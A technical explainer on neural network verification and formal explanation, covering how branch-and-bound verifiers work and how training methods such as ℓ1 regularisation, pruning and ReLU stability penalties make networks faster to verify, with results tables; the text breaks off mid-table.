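# Training neural networks so that they can be verified and explained

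## What verifiers and explainers compute, and how training changes the cost

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing checks inputs one at a time, while a proof covers the whole set, including inputs nobody thought to try. The field grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and its test cases now include aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers, malware detection and power grids. Formal explanation is a newer field that uses the same proofs to find a few features of an input that guarantee the network's decision, whatever values the other features take. For a refused loan application, it might show that the applicant's income and debts guarantee the refusal regardless of the other entries.

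Verifying and explaining a network can both take exponential time in the worst case. The actual time depends heavily on the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and engineers have mostly trained networks without considering how hard they would be to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) described this as a missed opportunity and proposed "co-design", which means training a network to be both robust and quick to verify. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and sometimes limits what the network can represent.

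### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes an input x through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a vector of biases bᵢ, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. In most verification research that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

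z₀ = x

ẑᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0)

Each entry of ẑᵢ is the weighted input of one neuron. The neuron is active when that number is positive and inactive when it is negative. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one score f(x)ⱼ for each class j, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

A verification query is the question of whether a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Programs usually answer it by searching for a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the query by a set 𝒳 of allowed inputs and a set 𝒴 of undesired outputs, and the task is to determine whether some x in 𝒳 has f(x) in 𝒴. If the answer is SAT (satisfiable), the program also returns such an x as the counterexample. UNSAT means that no such x exists, so the property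 holds.

The two sets can describe a physical situation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved among other things that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Most research, though, concerns local robustness. Take an input x₀ that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, and a perturbation radius ε. The query is whether

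f(x)_c > f(x)_j for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change to any single feature, so each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. An equivalent task is to find the smallest value of f(x)_c − f(x)_j over all such x and j. If this value is negative, an attacker can change the decision.

Researchers evaluate a classifier by running this query on every image in a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves it robust. A query that runs out of time counts as a failure, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is both correct and robust, and it depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit.

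### How a complete verifier works

A network without ReLUs would be a linear function, and minimising a linear function over a box of inputs is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With ReLUs, the problem is no longer a linear program, because each ReLU consists of two linear pieces joined at zero. A complete verifier, which given enough time either proves the property or returns a counterexample, has to work out which piece applies.

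It begins by bounding every neuron. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the values entering a layer, then the weighted inputs of that layer lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Repeating this layer by layer is interval bound propagation. The verifier then looks at the signs. A neuron whose lower bound is at least zero is always active, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with the identity function. A neuron whose upper bound is at most zero always outputs zero. Both are stable neurons. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier splits the query in two, one case with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Once every neuron has a fixed phase the network is linear again, and a linear program settles the case. With k unstable neurons there are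 at most 2ᵏ cases.

Consider a network with a single input x, which may lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], and two hidden neurons with weighted inputs 2x − 0.5 and x − 0.5. The first ranges over [0.3, 0.7] and never changes sign, so it is stable and the verifier writes 2x − 0.5 in its place. The second ranges over [−0.1, 0.1] and is unstable. Let the output be

y = 0.6 − max(2x − 0.5, 0) + 4 · max(x − 0.5, 0)

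and let the property be y > 0. Interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.6 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.1, which settles nothing. So the verifier makes one split. For x ≤ 0.5 the second neuron outputs zero and y = 1.1 − 2x, whose smallest value is 0.1. For x ≥ 0.5 the output is y = 2x − 0.9, and its smallest value is again 0.1. The property holds in both cases and therefore everywhere. Two unstable neurons would have meant up to four cases, and thirty would have meant up to a billion.

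The interval bound failed here because it combined the worst value of the first neuron, which needs x = 0.6, with the worst value of the second, which needs x ≤ 0.5, and no single x satisfies both. Interval bounds get looser as depth increases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂ gives 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because it doesn't track that the two terms share the same inputs.

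Better methods keep each bound as a linear function of the original input. For an unstable neuron with weighted input z between l and u, the ReLU lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example above, the slopes 0 and 1 both give y ≥ −0.1 again, but λ = 0.5 gives y ≥ 0.1 and proves the property without a split. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. A verifier that uses only these bounds, without splitting, is incomplete. Its proofs are sound, but it may return "unknown" for a true property.

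Most complete verifiers now combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They build a tree of cases, recompute the bounds at each branch, and abandon a branch as soon as the bounds rule out a violation, so they usually check far fewer than 2ᵏ cases. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, includes the split conditions in the bound computation, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program at each leaf and can bound thousands of cases together on a graphics processor.

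Loose bounds therefore leave more branches open and also make the verifier treat some neurons as unstable when their weighted inputs never change sign. The number of unstable neurons matters more than the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need a split, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need one. Stability depends on the query as well as the network. The same neuron may be stable around one image and unstable around the next, and a larger ε can make stable neurons unstable but not the reverse.

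### Why a worst-case result leaves room for easy networks

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A suitable certificate that one exists can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds such a certificate in polynomial time on every instance, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness alongside their verifier, Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof.

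One half of the proof shows that the problem is hard by translating 3-SAT into a network, using small groups of neurons as logic gates. 3-SAT is the standard hard problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list is true. The group meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output.

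The other half of the proof shows that the problem is no harder than NP, and the repair to this half is more useful to an engineer. The original argument guessed a counterexample and ran the network on it, without showing that some counterexample has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, then use a linear program to check whether any counterexample fits that pattern. It follows that networks with a bounded number of ReLUs can be verified in polynomial time, however many linear nodes they have. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, extends membership in NP to networks with any piecewise linear activation function.

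All the difficulty therefore comes from unstable ReLUs, whose phase is not fixed. The NP-completeness proof shows that hard networks exist by building them from logical formulas, with weights chosen so that the sign of a neuron encodes a choice. Networks used in practice don't have to be built this way, and training may find weights that classify about as well and leave few neurons unstable. If the number of unstable neurons, k, grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size, the number of possible phase combinations, at most 2ᵏ, grows only polynomially.

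A tool called ReluSplitter provides good evidence that the difficulty of verifying a network lies in its weights and not in the function they compute. It takes a network and a property and builds a second network that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, and the property becomes harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes ReluSplitter among its benchmarks. The two best tools in the competition still solved all 120 ReluSplitter queries, but the fifth-best on this set solved 78% and the ninth-best 28%. Training for verifiability is meant to do the opposite and make properties easier to verify.

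But if every neuron is stable around an input, the network is linear across the whole query set, and for a large ε a linear function may be too simple to classify correctly.

### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation of a decision is a set S of input features that guarantees the decision by itself. In the version that Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use, S is sufficient for the input x if

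f(x_S ; x̃_S̄) = f(x) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The notation describes an input that takes its values from x on the features in S and from x̃ on the rest. Earlier work let the other features take any value. The limit ε makes the check more feasible, but it also makes the explanation depend on ε. If the network is robust at x for that radius, the empty set is already sufficient and explains nothing, so explanations are informative only at radii where robustness fails.

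Checking whether a given S is sufficient is a verification query in which the features in S have intervals of zero width. The set of all features always passes, so the interest lies in small sets, and the usual way to find one is greedy:

1. Start with S containing all n features.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether S is still sufficient without it.
3. If so, drop the feature for good. Otherwise keep it.
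4. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

This takes one query per feature, or 784 for a 28 × 28 image. The result is subset-minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it loses the guarantee. Freeing more features only enlarges the set of inputs to check, so if S failed without feature i when i was tested, any later, smaller S will fail without it too. This argument needs a complete verifier. If the verifier answers "unknown" or runs out of time, it is safe to keep the feature, and the final set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

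A subset-minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest sufficient one. Suppose a loan application clears the threshold by 9 points. Letting feature A vary can lower the score by at most 6 points, letting B or C vary can lower it by at most 4 each, and the losses add up. If the procedure tries A first, it drops A, finds that also dropping either B or C could lower the score by 10, and ends with the explanation {B, C}. If it tries B and C first, it drops both for a total loss of at most 8 and ends with {A}. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but only {A} is cardinally-minimal, meaning that no sufficient explanation has fewer features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, warn that the greedy result can depend strongly on the order of deletion.

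Successive queries in the greedy procedure differ only slightly, so a verifier can reuse earlier results. Elsaleh and colleagues record the combinations of neuron phases ruled out in one query and reuse them in later, stricter queries. Across three tasks, including the search for explanations, this made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. That speedup is small compared with the exponential growth in verification time.

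Finding the smallest explanation is a fundamentally harder problem. Barceló and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The question is whether there exists a set of at most B features such that, for all values of the remaining features, the decision stays the same. Checking the "for all" part is a verification query, which is already hard, and the "there exists" part ranges over exponentially many sets. Even if every verification query were answered instantly, a polynomial number of queries would not be enough under standard assumptions, and Refaeli and colleagues put the worst case at exponentially many.

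Weakening the guarantee does not obviously make explanations easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a result of Wäldchen and colleagues on explanations that preserve the decision only with high probability. For classifiers expressed as logical formulas, computing such explanations is hard for NP^PP, a class that contains the polynomial hierarchy.

However, the difficulty depends heavily on the type of model. The same 2020 paper shows that finding the smallest explanation is NP-complete for decision trees but takes only polynomial time for a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold. Each feature in a perceptron contributes separately, so it is enough to rank the features by importance and check whether the top k are sufficient. The loan example works the same way because its losses add up.

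### What verifiers can handle now

The annual verification competition best shows how large a network verifiers can handle. In the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, on networks of 300 ReLUs, within the limit of 116 seconds each; the original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 queries and about 89% of the TinyImageNet queries. The organisers of those two benchmarks had already removed the queries that a simple bound could prove. It also solved all 18 queries on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of these queries allow only one pixel to change.

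A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries, while a tool that ranked tenth overall reported proofs for all 200. Networks trained for certification can also be hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of a set of 60 queries about such networks, 18 of which it had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. Memory also limits verification, because standard implementations must fit the weights and the bound matrices on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes.

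The reliability of a verification claim also depends on which program produced the proof. Verifiers contain bugs, and their proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while the network runs in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer from the winning tool and 94 answers from the fourth-place tool that were either incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

### What training can change

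Training can speed up verification most directly by reducing the number of splits. A penalty during training can push neurons to keep one sign around the training inputs, which lowers k. Sparse weights help more modestly, by leaving fewer variables in each linear program. Tighter bounds help even when k stays the same, because the verifier can discard branches sooner. Training can also minimise the computed worst case itself.

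If a network's weights and activations take only two values, the network can be written as a logical formula and checked with solvers that have been developed over decades. Such networks can still be hard to verify. On three binarized traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition, general-purpose verifiers found counterexamples to as many as 36 of 45 queries but proved no properties. Bassan and colleagues report that finding the smallest explanation also remains hard for binarized networks.

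Bounding how sensitive the network is to its input can make the search unnecessary. If no score can change by more than L times the change in the input, then a lead of more than 2Lε for the top class proves that no input change of size ε or less can alter the prediction. Computing that lead takes one run of the network. Training becomes harder, though, because it has to keep L small and the lead large at the same time.

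Limiting the interaction between features can make explanations easier to compute. When each feature adds a separate term to the score, as in an additive model, an explanation can be found by ranking the features instead of searching over subsets of them. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the second-level hardness returns if the terms may combine even a small, fixed number of features, unless the model satisfies another condition, such as sparse overlap between the terms.

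The last option is to use a smaller model, either a network with fewer neurons from the start or a simpler surrogate that imitates the large network and is verified in its place. A surrogate may take very little computation to verify, but the proof is about the surrogate and applies to the original only as far as someone can bound the difference between the two.

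## Penalising dense weights and switching neurons during training

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues combined sparse weights and stable neurons in a single training method, and later papers still compare their own with it. The team tested it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their main network has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons, with about 4,800 ReLUs in total on MNIST.

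### The recipe

1. Train on attacked images. For each training image, search by gradient steps for a change within ε that raises the loss, and train on the changed image. The radius grows from 0.01 to ε over the first half of training. This is adversarial training.
2. Add to the loss the sum of the absolute values of the weights, times a small multiplier (0.00002 on MNIST, 0.00001 on CIFAR-10). This is ℓ₁ regularisation, and it pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
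3. Set every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to exactly zero.
4. Count how often each neuron is active on the training images. Replace a neuron that is active on fewer than 10% of them with zero, and one that is inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity function.
5. During training, also add a penalty that discourages unstable neurons.

Adversarial training makes the network robust but does not prove its robustness. The other steps reduce the computation needed for the proof. The two pruning steps slightly change the function the network computes. The verifier then checks the pruned network, so that is the version to deploy.

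Adversarial training already tends to produce small weights. In a linear model with output xW + b, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can raise the output by at most ε‖W‖₁, where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training against that attacker therefore penalises ‖W‖₁. Xiao and colleagues saw the same tendency in deeper networks, but it was too weak to make them verifiable.

### Why zero weights make verification cheaper

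For their experiments they used the complete verifier that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, had built. It turns a query into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with weighted input z between l and u, the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

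Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. A stable neuron does not need the variable a. The weighted input z is a sum with one term for each non-zero weight, so each zero weight removes a term from the program. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can be left out of the program entirely.

Smaller weights also tighten the bounds. Subtracting the two interval formulas gives the width of a neuron's interval as Σⱼ |wⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight on input j and uⱼ − lⱼ is the width of that input's interval. Narrower intervals cross zero less often, so the verifier has to split fewer neurons. This effect matters more now that leading verifiers no longer solve a linear program for each case. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues pruned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and verified them by branch and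 bound. They reported gains in certified accuracy of 12.5% to 24.5%.

Tjeng and colleagues had earlier tested pruning without retraining on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. Setting the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights to zero cut the mean time per image from 312.4 to 69.7 seconds. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, and certified accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%. Removing 90% of the first-layer weights cut the time to 22.2 seconds but raised clean error to 4.93%. Certified accuracy fell slightly to 81.2% even though fewer queries ran out of time, probably because the heavier pruning had made the network less robust.

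Removing single weights doesn't always help this much. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared weight pruning with neuron pruning on fully connected networks, using three verification tools. Weight pruning was effective only on small networks and at high rates, such as 90% of the weights. Neuron pruning helped every tool, as one would expect, since the verifier never has to split a removed neuron.

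### What each step contributed on MNIST

Xiao and colleagues added the steps one at a time on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The table leaves out the stability penalty.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean unstable neurons | Mean solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 |
| + ℓ₁ regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 21.99 |
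| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 11.71 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 6.43 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others. Its queries had a time limit of one hour instead of 120 seconds, and it covers only the first 100 test images because the verifier was so slow. The verifier ran out of time on 77 of them. The mean times of 2,970 and 6.43 seconds suggest a 460-fold speedup, but 2.87% of the queries in the last row also hit their 120-second limit. If each of these had run for a full hour, the mean would have been about 106 seconds and the speedup 28-fold. The true speedup under equal limits lies between these two figures.

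All four networks were probably about equally robust, since each still classified between 95.0% and 95.4% of the images correctly under a strong gradient attack. The rise in certified accuracy therefore came mostly from proofs that the verifier could now finish. Clean accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points in total.

Xiao and colleagues present ℓ₁ regularisation as a way to make weights sparse, but it also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons, and much of its benefit may have come from that reduction. Weight pruning is better evidence that a smaller program is faster to solve, because it halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged.

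### The stability penalty

If u and l are a neuron's upper and lower bounds, the product sign(u)·sign(l) is +1 when the neuron is stable and −1 when it is unstable. Training cannot use this product, because it is flat on both sides of the jump and gives gradient descent no direction. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth penalty:

F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For an unstable neuron with u = 2 and l = −1, the sum 1 + u·l is −1 and the penalty is about +0.76. For a stable neuron with u = 2 and l = 0.5, the sum is 2 and the penalty is about −0.96. Training lowers the total, so it favours stable neurons.

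For an unstable neuron with u = 2 and l = −1, the derivative of F is about −0.84 with respect to l and +0.42 with respect to u. Gradient descent therefore raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one, and it pushes twice as hard on the lower bound, which is nearer to zero. The neuron tends to become stable when the nearer bound crosses zero.

The formula works poorly for very wide and very narrow intervals. With u = 5 and l = −5, the penalty is almost exactly 1 and its slope is practically zero, so it does almost nothing to make the neuron stable. With u = 0.1 and l = −0.1, the penalty is −0.757, against −0.762 for a neuron that has just become stable. Making the neuron stable would therefore barely reduce the penalty, although the verifier still has to split the neuron while it is unstable.

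Every neuron's penalty has the same multiplier in the loss, which Xiao and colleagues chose by trying a range of values. They used 0.0001 or 0.00012 for MNIST and 0.001 or 0.002 for CIFAR-10, where they applied the penalty only during the last fifth of training to save time.

### Where the bounds come from

The verifier computes its bounds by solving linear programs, which would be far too slow inside a training loop. Xiao and colleagues instead trained with interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications and lets gradients pass through. Their "naive interval arithmetic" is the layer-by-layer interval bound propagation described earlier.

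The improved version multiplies the weight matrices of neighbouring layers wherever the neurons between them are always active, so that terms from the same input can cancel. For all other neurons it uses ordinary interval arithmetic. For example, take an input z in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons with weighted inputs z + 2 and 2 − z, and let the output be the sum of the two neurons. Naive interval arithmetic puts the neurons in [2, 3] and [1, 2] and the output in [3, 5]. But both neurons are always active, so their ReLUs leave the weighted inputs unchanged, and the improved version computes the output as (z + 2) + (2 − z) = 4 for every z.

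The improved method needs on the order of d² extra matrix multiplications for a network with d layers, and it uses much more memory. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues had to cut the number of images per training step from 128 to 16.

Both methods were accurate in the first two layers of the MNIST networks. Compared with the verifier's bounds, the improved method overcounted unstable neurons by at most 0.4% and the naive method by at most 1.7%. Both were less accurate in the third layer. At ε = 0.1, in the network trained without the penalty, the verifier found 31.7 unstable neurons on average, the improved method 43.4 (37% too many) and the naive method 70.0 (about 120% too many). With the penalty, the verifier found 14.7, the improved method 19.0 and the naive method 33.5 (128% too many).

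Interval bounds never miss an unstable neuron, but they also lead training to penalise neurons that are already stable, which restricts the network for no benefit. At ε = 0.1 this hardly mattered, and certified accuracy was 94.3% with either method. At ε = 0.2, the penalty with naive bounds gave 85.54%, less than the 86.45% reached with no penalty, and it left more unstable neurons (217 against 198). The same happened at ε = 0.3.

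### Results with the penalty

The next table compares networks trained with all the other steps against networks that were also trained with the stability penalty, using improved bounds. The time limit was 120 seconds per image.

| Data and radius | Clean accuracy, without → with | Certified accuracy, without → with | Mean solving time in seconds, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 6.43 → 0.49 |
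| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 11.80 → 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 21.75 → 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 82.91 → 22.33 |

The penalty works well on MNIST, where it made solving 4 to 13 times as fast and raised certified accuracy by about 3 points, while lowering clean accuracy by less than half a point. It is much harder to justify on CIFAR-10. At the smaller radius, certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, while clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. At the larger radius, certified accuracy nearly tripled, but clean accuracy fell by about 10 points. The network may also have become less robust, since its accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

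These speedups count only the time spent solving the program. The verifier first has to compute bounds and build the program, which took 9.61 seconds per image on MNIST at ε = 0.1 without the penalty and 4.98 seconds with it. Counting both stages, the time fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a 3-fold speedup rather than a 13-fold one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the overall speedup was about 1.3-fold.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the solving time. The MNIST networks trained with the penalty for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 both had about 101 unstable neurons on average, yet the ε = 0.3 network took almost six times as long to solve. Xiao and colleagues noted that some queries stayed slow despite having few unstable neurons, but did not explain why.

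They also trained a larger network with four convolutional layers, two layers of 512 neurons and, on MNIST, about 48,000 ReLUs. They had to use naive bounds in training because of memory limits, and they verified only the first 1,000 test images because the verifier was slow. At ε = 0.1, clean accuracy was 98.95%, certified accuracy was 95.60%, and no query timed out. Solving took 0.27 seconds on average, but computing the bounds and building the program took 157 seconds.

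The penalty did not remove the practical limit on network size. At ε = 0.3, the larger network classified images more accurately and withstood attacks better than the small one, but its certified accuracy was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small one. The verifier ran out of time on 24% of the images. On CIFAR-10, building took 336 seconds per image at the smaller radius and 402 at the larger, and the larger network had lower certified accuracy than the small one at both.

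All these figures date from 2018, and the timings come from a commercial solver running on eight processor cores. Current verifiers that compute bounds on graphics processors would probably shorten both columns of times, though not necessarily in the same proportion. Other methods already did better on CIFAR-10 in 2018. Xiao and colleagues cite a network by Mirman and colleagues, trained directly on a computed worst-case bound, that reached 54.20% clean and 35.20% certified accuracy on 500 images, at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

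### How the method goes wrong

A penalty that is too strong makes the network too simple. With a multiplier of 0.0005 on MNIST, about four times the chosen value, Xiao and colleagues cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the original and made solving 65 times as fast, but clean accuracy fell by a full percentage point. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that accuracy falls at weaker penalties on harder data, where the network needs more of its neurons to switch.

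Too much ℓ₁ regularisation can do worse damage. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained networks to predict costs in a facility-planning problem, then optimised over them with the same kind of mixed-integer program. With an ℓ₁ multiplier of 0.0001, the solving time for the deepest network fell from 702 to 0.61 seconds and its predictions improved slightly. With a multiplier of 0.01, the prediction error rose more than tenfold because the network had become nearly constant. A constant function is very easy to verify, so a reported speedup is hard to judge without the network's accuracy.

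Depth causes a different problem, because the penalty relies on interval bounds. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that these bounds typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. Most neurons in a deep network may then look unstable and have very wide intervals, where the stability penalty is flat.

Tsay's experiments fit this explanation. On small regression networks, where the bounds had to hold over the whole input range instead of a small region around each image, the penalty "failed to produce tractable models in nearly all of the settings". With five hidden layers of 25 neurons, at least 111 of the 125 neurons stayed unstable on average, and the mean solving time was at least 1,250 seconds, against a limit of 1,800. Tsay suggests that the gradient signal is too weak. The looseness of the bounds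 can't be the whole reason, because a penalty on the distance to zero worked on the same networks with the same interval bounds. Tsay may also have set the multiplier too low, since even the largest value hardly changed the prediction error. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports a similar failure on a clothing-image classifier trained with the stability penalty for ε = 0.3, on which the verifier proved none of the queries.

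The gains may also be limited to the training radius. The penalty uses bounds computed at that radius and does not reward neurons for staying stable at larger ones. Tjeng and colleagues measured how stability changes with the radius in three MNIST networks trained to be robust at ε = 0.1. In one of them, the number of neurons that the verifier could not prove stable rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. That network was trained without the stability penalty, and the other two showed no such jump, so this is only indirect evidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius and verified it only at that radius, so their results do not show how much of the speedup remains at other radii.

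Training for the largest radius of interest is the safer choice, since stability at one radius also holds at smaller radii, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. On MNIST, the network trained with the penalty for ε = 0.3 classified 97.33% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.68% for the one trained for ε = 0.1.

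## Later ways of making ReLU networks quicker to verify

Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty relied on interval bounds, which become looser in deeper networks, and they tested it with only one verifier. Some later researchers tried other ways of finding and removing unstable neurons. Others tightened the bounds or shrank the network instead.

### Comparing ways to stabilise neurons

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, compared 18 training algorithms, made by pairing three ways of stabilising neurons with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable. The 2018 penalty was one of the three. The other two change the network directly:

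- Bias shaping picks the unstable neurons that are closest to being stable and shifts their biases just far enough. If a neuron's weighted input lies in [−0.2, 2.2], adding 0.2 to its bias moves the range to [0, 2.4], and the neuron is always active.
- Stable pruning removes the unstable neurons whose upper bound is closest to zero, because these are inactive almost everywhere.

Both methods act once every few training batches, on 2% or 5% of the neurons at a time, so that the remaining weights can adapt in between. The estimator that needs the least computation only records which neurons switch on or off between training images in a batch. A second also samples points within the perturbation radius. The other four compute bounds, ranging from plain interval arithmetic to the optimised linear bounds of α-CROWN.

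Of 1,288 queries in the 2022 verification competition, 1,156 took less than 30 seconds, nearly all because a coarse bound proved them or a simple attack refuted them. Faster branching would make little difference to such queries, so Xu and colleagues picked radii at which proofs and counterexamples were about equally common, which on MNIST meant 0.012 to 0.020. They tested each network on 50 queries (10 images at 5 radii), with a limit of 300 seconds on one processor core. They used two MNIST networks, one with two layers of 256 neurons and one with six, and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The verifiers were α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, all of which split on unstable neurons.

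The 2018 penalty raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points on the two-layer network and by 55 points on the six-layer one, with no loss of clean accuracy. Most neurons in the convolutional network were already stable, and the best method, stable pruning, added about one point. With no loss of accuracy, the number of solved queries rose by a factor of up to 5.92 across all combinations, and the largest speedup was 14-fold, for MN-BaB on the two-layer network. Accepting a loss of about one point of accuracy raised that speedup to more than 30-fold.

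These two headline figures come from different verifiers. MN-BaB had already solved all 50 queries on both MNIST networks before any stabilisation, so stabilisation could only make it faster. It could not run the convolutional network. A query also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, so a higher count does not always mean more proofs. The MNIST radii are far below the 0.1 to 0.3 that Xiao and colleagues used.

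Using tighter bounds during training was not worth the extra time. With α-CROWN's optimised bounds, training with the penalty took more than five times as long as training an ordinary network, and it was too slow to use on the convolutional network. Three faster estimators gave the best results: the training images alone, plain intervals, and symbolic intervals, which keep track of shared inputs. Which of the three worked best depended on the network and the verifier.

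### Rewarding neurons that behave the same way nearby

If training images alone can show which neurons are unstable, training may not need bounds at all. Liu, Zhao and colleagues took this route in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. They call a neuron consistent if its weighted input has the same sign at an image x and at a changed image x′ within the radius ε. Their loss is

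CE(f(x), y) − β · min over x′ of Σ NBC(n, x, x′)

where CE is the usual classification loss for the true label y, NBC is 1 for a consistent neuron n and 0 otherwise, and β sets the strength. The minimum means that training searches, by gradient steps, for the x′ that makes the most neurons switch.

A count of neurons has no useful gradient, so the implementation uses a substitute. For each hidden layer, it takes the cosine similarity between the weighted inputs at x and those at x′. It divides this similarity by 2 for the smallest layer, 4 for the next smallest and so on, which leaves the wide layers freer to extract features. For the output layer, it subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between x and x′.

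Cosine similarity only loosely reflects whether two vectors have the same signs. The vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998, even though one of the two neurons has switched. Neither neuron switches between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), but their similarity is only 0.02. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained three MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds each. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output.

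| Network (parameters) and radius | Adversarial training | TRADES | Stability penalty | Behaviour consistency |
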